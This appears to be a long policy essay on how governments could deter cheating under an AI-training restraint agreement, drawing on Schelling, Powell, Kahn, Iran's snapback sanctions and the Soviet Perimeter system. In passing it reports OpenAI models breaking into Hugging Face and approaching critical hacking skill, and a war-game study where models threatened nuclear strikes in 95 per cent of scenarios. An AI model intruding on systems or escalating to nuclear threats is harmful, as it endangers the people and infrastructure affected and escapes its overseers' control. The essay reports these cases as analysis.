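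Refusing an inspection would be a sign of guilt, though not a reliable one. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the early 1990s but went on obstructing inspectors for years. Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had worried more about showing Iran how weak he was than about how the United States would respond. A government that kept other military secrets in the same building as its computers might also refuse, and its rival would have to judge whether it was cheating without seeing inside.

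The draft lets any member with "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence take what it calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other members promise not to retaliate. The government that feels threatened judges the evidence for itself, and the council reviews its decision only afterwards. The draft does not threaten a return to racing in response to suspected cheating. A government that wanted to leave and train its own models would first have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

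## Where a chance outside either side's control could come from

A lottery makes a threat smaller but no easier to believe, because if the draw came up "race", the two governments could agree to ignore it. A public ceremony or a neutral umpire would make ignoring the result more embarrassing, but nobody could force the governments to race.

Schelling's black box avoids the problem because the device itself starts the war. No device could start an AI race, because a race is not a single event. Companies have to order chips, engineers have to build and test models, and someone has to pay for it all for months or years. A government can step in at any point. The chance therefore has to lie in people who would start racing without orders and would be hard to stop. (Schelling also mentioned giving the power to punish to sadists, but a government can usually dismiss a hawk it has appointed.)

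Several groups might behave this way after a breach. Schelling's cases imply that the risk from any of them would have to be real and visible, rise with cheating, fall with compliance, and be hard for the governments to end at will.

### Companies that race without orders

AI companies are the most obvious source. Under a restraint agreement they would still have engineers, chips, customers and investors who expect growth. If news broke that a Chinese laboratory had trained a forbidden model, an American company could hire researchers and prepare a large training run without waiting for the White House, expecting the limits to lapse soon. Its domestic competitors would notice and do the same. Within weeks the whole industry might be ready to race and lobbying for permission, although no official had decided anything.

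This risk is real, and a rival could see some of it in job advertisements and chip orders. But companies would also push against the limits in quiet times, and that pressure would not deter cheating. The pressure also might not fall once the cheater gave in, because a company that had spent billions preparing for a training run would still want to use what it had bought.

A working agreement would also give each government ways to stop its companies, such as licences, inspectors and a count of the chips. A company could prepare to race but could not easily start a large training run that its government had forbidden.

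Companies can also pause training on their own. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (The Free Press Journal) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. One of its models had broken into Hugging Face, and another seemed close to a critical level of hacking skill. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also accepted new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A would-be cheater might conclude that laboratories can slow down even in a competitive market. But OpenAI was reacting to the behaviour of its own models, and news that a rival had pulled ahead might have had the opposite effect.

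### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

Some companies have written their rivals' conduct into their safety rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and made the promise conditional. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

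The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July covers three situations. "Highly capable" here means, roughly, able to replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
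| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the first two situations, the promise to delay depends on evidence about other companies. The first promise lapses if Anthropic has no clear evidence that a competitor is far behind, even if that competitor is not ahead. A single secretive laboratory could cancel the second promise. Suspicion or a false alarm could therefore loosen these pledges as easily as proof.

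The rewrite shows how restraint can weaken without any government deciding that it should. Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise because of what it expected its rivals to do. It explained that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

OpenAI kept more discretion. It wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a line quoted by Fortune (2025). The Decoder reported that this was on the condition that the overall level of risk does not increase. Schelling distrusted this kind of "may" because the speaker remains free to choose. But governments do not fully control OpenAI's choice, so a clause that is a weak threat coming from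 OpenAI could still create a real risk for Washington and Beijing. The clause may not last. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but was rewriting it by August.

These pledges are public and tied to rivals' conduct, and Anthropic's would apply again if the evidence improved. But a company released from a promise to slow down won't necessarily speed up, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table does not cover. Companies also made these pledges when governments had no agreement. If a law capped training runs, Anthropic would have to obey it whatever its competitors did, so loosening its pledge would affect only what the law still allowed.

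### Politicians and security services

Governments have less power over their legislatures and voters than over companies with licences. In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Senate already had doubts about it, and after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked senators to postpone their vote. They never ratified it. A Soviet apology could not have restored support for the treaty in Washington. Yet its failure in the Senate did not force either government into an arms race it did not want. Both broadly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them.

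A breach of an AI agreement could turn a legislature against restraint, or help elect a president who promised to win the AI race. Foreign officials could follow the political reaction in the newspapers, and neither government could end it at will. But an election may come years after the breach, and voters care about many other things, so cheating might add little to the risk. The Chinese government would also find it harder to claim that voters had forced it to act, though it does have to take nationalist anger into account.

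Security services react to an alarm sooner, but in secret. An agency that suspects a rival of cheating could persuade its government to start a hidden training programme as insurance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its secret work on them. Ken Alibek, who helped run that work and later defected, wrote that he had believed the Americans were doing the same. A hidden AI programme could grow in the same way, but it would not deter a would-be cheater that didn't know about it. If the other side found out, it would probably see the programme as a second breach rather than a consequence of the first.

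### Keeping the ability to race

None of these groups could restart a race without laboratories that could still compete. Years of restraint would weaken that ability, because companies would lay off researchers they no longer needed and their chips would go out of date. A side that had fallen behind might then be unable to race.

Spending and hiring that follow a breach are harder to reverse. A company that has ordered chips and hired away a competitor's researchers has to pay for them even if the two governments settle. This would maintain some of the pressure to race, but a large data centre takes a year or more to build, so the governments would have time to intervene.

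*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) considers how a state that is behind can keep the ability to race. In its model, a leading state and a lagging state can each fund research in every period. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that hurts both states. The first state to accumulate enough discoveries reaches transformative AI, which greatly benefits that state and does lasting harm to the other. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries that will take.

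The leader and the laggard can avoid a race if the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some of its discoveries. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to hand one over, or the laggard resumes research, they race from then on.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but then the laggard's knowledge would stand still while the leader's grew. Once the laggard was too far behind to race, the leader could stop paying. The laggard would expect this and resume racing shortly before that point. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal could unravel from the start. Payments can still work in some cases, for example when discoveries are rare. Sharing technology, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to resume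 racing to matter.

The laggard must not be too close, though. With one set of Stafford and Trager's numbers, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing.

In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. If a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to hand over, the laggard cannot tell this from cheating, and the deal collapses into a race even though nobody has cheated. Stafford and Trager found that such a deal can still be worth making if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent and transformative AI is probably a long way off.

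In this model, the laggard gives up the race while the leader continues towards transformative AI, whereas a restraint agreement would hold both back. Stafford and Trager also rely on a permanent return to racing as the punishment, so the problem of renegotiation remains. Sharing would keep a weaker threatener able to race but would not make it more willing to do so.

It would also make the weaker side better at cheating. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model's real-world counterpart, promises countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving such help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of the studies they cite also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

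### Resuming part of the race

A government could also create the chance by taking a small, deliberate step towards racing. It could answer a forbidden training run with one of its own, or let its laboratories exceed the computing limit for three months. Such a step would raise the odds of a full race, as limited war raises the odds of all-out war in Schelling's theory.

Schelling thought that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, and because the Communists could lessen or aggravate the risk by how they responded. He also considered a single nuclear strike in reprisal for something less than all-out war. If the victim struck back in the same way, he wrote, the exchange might taper off or explode. Tit-for-tat training runs would kill far fewer people, but it would be just as hard to predict where they would stop.

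A threat to take a partial step is easier to believe than a threat of a full race because the threatener gains something from the step. If the cheater has learned something from a forbidden run, a matching run can help the threatener partly catch up. The threatener must still be willing to accept the step's risk.

For illustration, suppose the step undoes a share g of the breach for both sides, so that the cheater keeps 1 − g of its gain and the threatener recovers g of its loss. Let π be the chance that the step leads to a full race. The cheater is deterred if

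(1 − π)(1 − g) < πX,

and the threatener is willing to take the step if

(1 − π)g > πY.

Some value of π satisfies both only if g/(1 − g) is greater than Y/X. If the two sides fear a race equally, the step has to undo more than half the breach. If the threatener fears a race twice as much as the cheater does, the step has to undo more than two thirds.

Even then the workable range is small. If X and Y are both 4 and g is 0.6, π, the chance of a full race, has to be between about 9 and 13 per cent. If a full race begins after four further steps, each a reply to the one before, the chance of each reply has to be between about 55 and 60 per cent. At 70 per cent, the chance of a full race would be 24 per cent, and a threatener that knew this would not take the first step. One that underestimated the risk might take it, which would make its threat more believable and the agreement more dangerous.

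### Warnings instead of threats

Schelling reserved the word "threat" for a statement that the speaker will do something he would rather not do. If he would have good reason to do it anyway, he is giving a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, but one who says he will shoot is making a threat. A warning needs no commitment because the speaker will want to do what he says.

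Eric Drexler applied this distinction to AI in *Coercive Cooperation*. He wants great powers to move from an arms race to a stable balance based on defensive weapons, and suggests that one of them could press the other to make this move by pointing to the dangers of the race itself. Those dangers would be a natural consequence of continuing to compete, so nobody would have to impose them as a punishment. He thinks such a warning may be more credible and less provocative than a threat. He adds that if a government rejected mutual security while understanding that it was feasible, its rival could take this as a sign of hostility, and arming in response would also be a natural consequence.

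Under Drexler's illustrative payoffs, a small chance of a race would be enough to deter a government from abandoning cooperation. Mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each side, while domination is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser. If a race is worth 0 on average, a government that broke away from cooperation would gain at most 5 and risk losing 95. X would then be 19, and a chance of a race above 5 per cent would deter it. This depends on Drexler's assumption that a winner gains little more than it would have from cooperation.

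Under a restraint agreement, a government might say, "If you cheat, our companies and our legislature may start a race that we cannot stop." If true, this would be a warning. But Drexler's argument is mainly a reason to end a race that is already under way, whether or not anyone has cheated. Schelling noted that even a true warning can be hard to get across, because the speaker has to show evidence of what he would do. A government that benefits from seeming unable to stop a race would have trouble proving that it could not.

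### Whether a government could lose control and prove it

A restraint agreement requires each government to show that it can hold its companies back, but to threaten an uncontrolled race, a government has to show that it cannot. In the earlier example, where half of all breaches raise an alarm and X is 4, an alarm has to carry more than a 43 per cent chance of a slide. A government would have to convince its rival that it would lose control after almost every second alarm, and then ask the rival to trust it with an agreement.

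The contradiction is smaller if a loss of control on either side is enough to restart the race. If each government had a 25 per cent chance of failing to restrain its companies, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 44 per cent. A government considering cheating would then have to worry about its own companies as well as its rival's.

A government's control over its own AI companies may also weaken after a rival breaches the agreement. While the agreement holds, companies can tell their investors that foreign competitors face the same limits. After a breach, they would have a better case in court and more support in the legislature, and the government might struggle to enforce rules it had enforced easily a month before. A rival could more readily believe this than a claim that the government had never been in control. It would be more believable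 if the legal limits could lapse quickly but took a long time to restore.

Still, each government would have reason to doubt that the other had lost control of its laboratories. Stafford and Trager point out that the United States can nationalise technologies important to its security and that the Chinese government and technology sector are already closely linked. Both governments can also restrict exports and academic collaboration. American officials would probably be more doubtful about Beijing's loss of control than Chinese officials would be about Washington's.

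Such a threat would therefore probably deter Chinese cheating better than American cheating. To deter an American breach, China would have to rely partly on the breach's consequences inside the United States. A president who had secretly approved one forbidden training run would find it hard to tell every other American laboratory to keep to the limits.

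## Making the slide partly automatic

If a government cannot convince a rival that it would lose control of its own companies, it might give up some control on purpose. It could write the consequence of cheating into a law or a computer program that takes effect unless somebody intervenes. In his footnote about the black box, Schelling suggested that an automatic device might even be less risky, because it gives the enemy less reason to test whether its owner will back down. An enemy who expects the owner to back down will hold out, which prolongs the danger.

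Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the extreme case, a doomsday machine, in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A computer connected to sensors all over the United States would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil. No president would have to choose suicide, so the usual reason for doubting such a threat would disappear.

Kahn also criticized the machine. He wanted a deterrent to be controllable as well as frightening, but if this one failed, it would kill too many people and nobody would have a chance to intervene. He then imagined a version for smaller offences, which is closer to what a restraint agreement would need. The Americans would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program the machine to blow up the world if the Soviets violated the code. Kahn expected the Soviets to build their own machine, with a code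 that might contradict the American one. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows another problem. The Soviet leaders build the machine but delay announcing it, so it deters nobody, and an attack ordered by a deranged American general sets it off.

### Sanctions that return by default

Governments have tried a much milder legal device. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations Security Council agreed to lift sanctions in return. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so the negotiators arranged for the Council to vote on keeping sanctions lifted instead of on reimposing them.

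The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) gives the procedure, usually called snapback. Any government in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the resolution passed, six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again at midnight after the thirtieth day. Because a single veto could defeat the resolution, the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back alone, and Russia and China could not stop them.

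The penalty then went unused for years. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed its limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67. Britain, France and Germany complained but did not start the 30 days. One likely reason is that Iran had given notice, recorded in the resolution, that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. The three governments still hoped to revive the deal, and using the penalty would probably have ended what was left of it. The procedure took the decision away from Russia and China but left it with governments that disliked the consequences of using the penalty.

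The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that the United States was no longer part of the deal, and the Council took no action. Although snapback needed no majority, it still depended on agreement about who could trigger it.

Britain, France and Germany finally triggered snapback in August 2025, about seven weeks before the resolution and its snapback provision were due to expire. The approaching deadline seems to have moved them more than any single violation. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June. Since then inspectors have been unable to check on Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the sanctions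 relief, and the sanctions returned on the 27th.

Russia and China say the UN sanctions on Iran never returned. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports Russia's argument that the Americans and Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal themselves. Russia and China hold that the old sanctions ended for good when the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. Their objections have had practical effects. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee has no chair and cannot work, and that the two countries rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the mandate of the panel, which had never met. Britain insisted that the sanctions still bind every country.

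The default restored the penalty on paper, but enforcing it took new decisions that could be vetoed. A lapse of AI limits would be simpler in this respect. Sanctions hurt only if other countries refuse to trade, whereas a government whose limits have lapsed can let its own companies race without anyone's help. There would still be a legal dispute, with the accused government saying that the limits had never lapsed and that its rival was now the one cheating.

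### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building Kahn's machine with its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe in *Delegating Destruction*. Once somebody had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them, it tested its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

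Perimeter automated the judgement that an attack had happened but left the decision to retaliate to a person. It probably did little to deter the Americans during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and it became public only in 1993. But it may have reassured Soviet leaders that they could wait out a doubtful warning, since somebody would retaliate even if they were killed.

Russia reportedly still maintains the system, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, and some American analysts want the United States to build its own. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". But American law calls for a human in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep AI from making them, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*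 notes. The United States and China are the two governments most relevant to a restraint agreement, and both would probably hesitate to let a machine end one.

### Experiments on automated threats

No government is known to have threatened another with an automatic launch in a crisis, so the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine such a threat. In their scenario, it is 2030 and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other Russian AI systems will launch automatically when they detect a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

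The participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and how likely it was to use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether Britain should cross it. The table combines results from the journal article with the fuller results in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study.

| Sample | Expected nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing it | Expected nuclear use by mistake |
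|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% with automation, 38.5% without) | Slightly lower with automation | No significant difference (28.2% with automation, 26.3% without) |

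In the first study, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when a machine would decide, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would. The wording sharpened the contrast by stating that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later studies because a real system might well have an override. In those studies, the effect on the public's support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

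The members of Parliament each read both versions, in random order. They thought a launch was about equally likely in both, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, which nobody can bargain with. They may also have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

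These results support automation less than they seem to. A threat deters by making defiance more dangerous than compliance, but automation raised the public's fear of a launch by about as much when NATO stayed behind the line as when it crossed. The politicians' average answers show much the same. By subtraction, crossing the line added about 12 points to the risk when Putin decided and about 11 when the machine did. If people were less willing to cross, it was probably because the whole situation frightened them more. That might help in a single crisis, but in an agreement meant to last for decades, a machine that frightens those who comply gives them a reason to leave.

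The participants were also told in the story that the system was running, so they didn't have to wonder whether it existed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a real government could use tests, public statements and private messages to try to prove that its system was running. A rival would still wonder whether the system had a hidden off switch.

### A lapse clause, step by step

No government is known to have proposed an automatic clause for AI. The rules below are an illustration, assembled from the devices above.

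| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Renewal | The legal limits on training in both countries expire every 90 days unless both governments renew them |
| Alarm | A specified reading from the monitoring equipment suspends the limits and bars renewal |
| Delay | The suspension takes effect after 30 days, unless inspectors clear the accused government first |
| Draw | On the last day, a draw decides whether the suspension goes ahead |
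| Way back | If it does, the limits stay off for at least six months and return only through new laws |

Under a renewal rule, the limits lapse unless every government agrees to extend them, so a single reluctant government can end them and nobody has to decide to resume racing. If renewal requires inspectors to report that they could do their work, the limits also lapse when a cheater disables the monitors instead of setting them off.

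The limits could also expire for reasons that have nothing to do with cheating. Either government might hold up renewal to win a tariff dispute, or a deadlocked legislature might miss the date. In 2011 the US Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked, to force itself to agree on something better. It failed, and the cuts began in 2013, though later that year it voted to soften them. So an automatic penalty that nobody wants can take effect, and the people it hurts can renegotiate it afterwards.

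An automatic alarm removes the decision that Britain, France and Germany put off for six years. It has to be triggered by something a machine can detect, such as a broken seal on a rack of chips or a cluster that has run for longer than its licence allows. Such monitoring would cover only declared sites, so a cheater would build elsewhere. The Modern War Institute points out that American and British aircraft could detect the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and that there is unlikely to be an equivalent for superintelligence.

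Software can also misread what it measures. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report it as a real attack. If an alarm suspends the limits automatically, nobody can first judge whether it is false.

Tampering is another problem. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who found a hole in their opponent's nuclear command system exploited it. Keeping the equipment off the internet would not be enough, since the Stuxnet virus reached an Iranian enrichment plant that was cut off from it. If each government ran its own copy of the software, the two would have to decide what happens when the copies disagree. If both copies had to sound the alarm, a cheater could veto it by rigging its own copy to stay silent. If one alarm were enough, false alarms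 from either copy would count, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement could fake a reading.

To catch hidden sites, the alarm would have to weigh satellite pictures, purchase records and informants' stories, and an AI system could do that faster than a committee. The Soviet Union tried something similar with VRYAN, a program that estimated the risk of an American surprise attack. Its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already feared, and its results contributed to the war scare of 1983. The accused, or a forger, could also shape the evidence to mislead a modern system. AI Frontiers notes that designers have found it very hard to make AI withstand manipulated inputs.

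How an AI judge would behave is also unknown. In a simulated war game, three leading models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Those models were acting in a crisis, not judging evidence, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, two governments that signed an agreement because they distrusted advanced AI would have an obvious reason not to let it decide whether the agreement survives. One of those governments, or one of its companies, would probably also have built the system.

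The 30-day delay makes the threat less credible, because the two governments can use the time to strike a bargain, but it is meant to catch errors before they do harm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before people could work out what had gone wrong. The delay also lets a government that has started a forbidden run shut it down and escape the punishment. A threat must offer that way out if it is to make a government stop a run as well as deter it from starting one.

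It therefore matters a great deal who can stop the clock. Under the Iran resolution, the government that raised the complaint could stop it by reporting that the problem was solved. That suited the diplomats, but a would-be cheater could hope to persuade its accuser to do so. If only the inspectors' findings could stop the clock, cheating would be harder to settle quietly. But the machine might influence those findings. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment in which an AI system advised people in a position like Petrov's, and reports evidence that people rely too much on such advice. An inspector who knows that the alarm has sounded may mistake an empty warehouse for a hidden data centre.

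A deliberate random draw lets the two governments match the size of the threat to the offence. They could run it without trusting each other. Each seals a number from 0 to 99 in an envelope before the term begins. On the last day they open both envelopes, add the numbers and keep the last two digits of the sum. If the result is below an agreed figure, the limits lapse. As long as one government picks its number at random and keeps it secret, every result is equally likely, whatever the other does.

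A draw alone adds no credibility, because the two governments can ignore it. The renewal rule in this clause adds some, because once the limits have expired, the governments would have to pass new laws to override the result. How much it adds depends on how easily they could do that. In the earlier illustration, X is 4 and an inquiry has cleared most of the innocent, so each remaining alarm must carry a 51 per cent chance of the slide. If there is a one in four chance that the governments would override a lapse, the draw has to come up "lapse" 68 per cent of the time. If companies would also race after only four lapses in five, the figure rises to 85 per cent. If the governments were as likely as not to override a lapse, even a draw that always came up "lapse" would fall short, whether or not companies always raced.

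It allows a different kind of error from a software fault. A government that inspectors had caught breaking the agreement could escape by luck, while one that had only failed to prove its innocence might not. Leaders would have to explain this to their own people, and many would refuse to sign a clause that allowed it.

If the agreement could not be restored after a lapse, one false alarm would end it for good, and a government already in breach would have no reason to stop. But if restoring it were easy, the threat of a lapse would deter nobody. The six-month minimum and the requirement for new laws are compromises between these two problems. The requirement for new laws would bind the two governments unequally, because an American president could not make Congress act, while the Chinese leadership could restore its limits within days. Anyone in Washington considering a breach could therefore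 expect a Chinese lapse to be short.

The clause would also need an exception for faulty equipment, because it makes little sense to keep racing for six months over a broken sensor. That exception may be the design's weakest point. After a real breach, both governments would want the race to stop and neither would want to be seen forgiving a cheat, so both would have a reason to claim that the sensor was broken.

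## How a standoff over suspected cheating could run out of control

After an alarm, the two governments would probably have weeks or months before they slid into a race, either because a clause delayed it or because a race takes time to build up. In that time, the accused could end the dispute by shutting down the forbidden training run, or the accuser could end it by letting the matter drop. Until one of them gives way, companies keep hiring, intelligence agencies keep reporting suspicions, and the agreement becomes more likely to collapse.

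Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, models standoffs of this kind between nuclear powers, in which the shared risk of disaster rises until one side finds it too high and backs down. Some scholars of nuclear crises had taken leaders' reluctance to run risks as evidence against the theory. Powell replied that the theory predicts this reluctance. In his account, leaders hold out a little longer because they dislike backing down even more than they dislike the danger.

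### The highest risk each side would accept

Powell calls the largest risk of disaster that a state would run in order to prevail its resolve. For the cheater, this limit is the floor from Schelling's algebra, 1/(1 + X), because both mark the chance of a race at which cheating stops being worthwhile. The threatener gets 1 if the cheater stops, 0 if it lets the cheating stand, and −Y from a race. Running a risk r in order to prevail is therefore worth

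(1 − r) × 1 − rY = 1 − r(1 + Y),

which is better than giving way as long as r is below 1/(1 + Y).

If X is 4 and Y is 2.5, the cheater would accept a risk of up to 0.20 and the threatener up to 0.29, so the cheater yields first. If it knows both numbers, it has no reason to start the standoff, because it would run some risk and then lose anyway. If the threatener fears racing more, with Y at 7, its limit drops to 0.125, below the cheater's 0.20, and for the same reason it should drop the complaint at once. The standoff therefore favours whichever government fears racing less.

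Powell's formula also accounts for what a state loses by giving way. If a state gains w by prevailing, loses s by giving way and loses d in a disaster, its limit is (w + s)/(w + d). Suppose giving way would force the cheater's leaders to confess in public, a loss of 0.5. With X at 4, their limit rises to 1.5/5, or 0.30. If the threatener can drop the matter without any extra loss, its limit is still 0.29, so it is now the one that yields.

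This applies only if both sides consider a race worse than giving way, so small breaches are more likely than large ones to cause a standoff. In the earlier example of a single forbidden training run, X was 8 and Y was 7, so the limits are 0.11 and 0.125. Both are low, but they are so close that each government could reasonably think itself the firmer.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

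Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the loser pays as well as the winner, because both sides in a standoff run the risk until one of them quits. A side that is certain to lose should therefore stay out. Standoffs happen when each side thinks it may be willing to hold out longer than the other.

Suppose the cheater's X is 4 and it can't tell whether the threatener is timid and will quit once the risk reaches 5 per cent, or firm and will hold on past 20 per cent. The cheater could wait until the risk just passes 5 per cent and then give way if the threatener hasn't. This is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.75, against a timid threatener and −0.05 × 4, or −0.20, against a firm one. If the two are equally likely, the average is about 0.28, so cheating is worthwhile even though the cheater expects to back down half the time. It remains worthwhile as long as the chance of a timid threatener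 is above 21 per cent. A firm government with a believable threat can therefore still face a breach if its rival is unsure how firm it is.

Each side would usually give way before reaching its limit. A government's limit is the most risk it would accept if it were certain to prevail, but holding on a little longer only improves its odds. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's limit is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own limit is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. The total risk is greatest when it is hardest to tell which side is firmer, and falls when one side clearly is.

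In the model, a state does better when others believe it is tough, so each government has a reason to act as if it didn't mind racing. Within a restraint agreement, that reputation is harmful because each side is also trying to convince the other that it prefers restraint.

A would-be cheater facing a tough rival might also choose a smaller breach instead of none. In Powell's (2015) *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, a challenger chooses how much force to use, and more force brings more risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute of the two.

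In the basic model, a slide designed to build up slowly leaves more time for diplomacy but is no safer. The economist Barry Nalebuff (1986) found in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* that if a crisis becomes dangerous faster, both sides drop out sooner and run the same total risk, a result Powell relies on. If the danger grows by 1 per cent a week, it takes about 22 weeks to reach a limit of 20 per cent. At 5 per cent a week, it takes between four and five weeks.

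That result assumes that the danger stops when somebody gives way. But proving a shutdown may take months, and the race may keep building up in the meantime. If the proof takes ten weeks, the extra danger is about 10 per cent at the slower pace and 40 per cent at the faster one, so a slow build-up is much safer.

### An accused government with nothing to stop

Powell's contest ends when the accused gives way, the accuser gives way, or disaster happens. If the alarm was false, the accused cannot give way, because there is no forbidden training run to stop. A guilty government with X at 4 would give way by the time the risk reached 20 per cent, but an innocent one would have to wait for the accuser to give way, and the accuser's limit in the first example was 29 per cent.

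An innocent government can offer inspections, but it can't surrender a model that doesn't exist, and a suspicious accuser may take its failure to produce one as further evidence of guilt. The government could also switch off all its large data centres until the inspectors finished. It would lose far more by doing this than a guilty government would by closing one secret site, and the accuser might still believe that another site was running.

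If the accused refuses to give way, the accuser could in principle take that as evidence of innocence. Suppose it thinks the accused is as likely to be innocent as guilty, and that a guilty government is equally likely to give way at a risk of 20 or 40 per cent. If the risk passes 20 per cent and the accused still hasn't given way, half of the guilty possibilities are ruled out, and the chance of innocence rises to two in three. But the accuser may instead conclude that the accused is more resolute than it had thought, as a state does in Powell's model when its rival holds on. An intelligence service that has already reported cheating may prefer that explanation. A guilty government that expected its rival to consider innocence would also have a reason to hold on longer and act as if it had been falsely accused.

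### Fear of what the other side fears

The danger can rise by itself, but the two governments could also drive it up by reacting to each other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how a small chance of attack can grow when each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each knows that the other may shoot in self-defence, and that the other has the same worry, so both have a reason to shoot first.

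After an alarm over suspected cheating, countries would escalate by speeding up AI development rather than by shooting. A government might quietly tell its laboratories to prepare large training runs as a precaution. Its rival, expecting this, would do the same.

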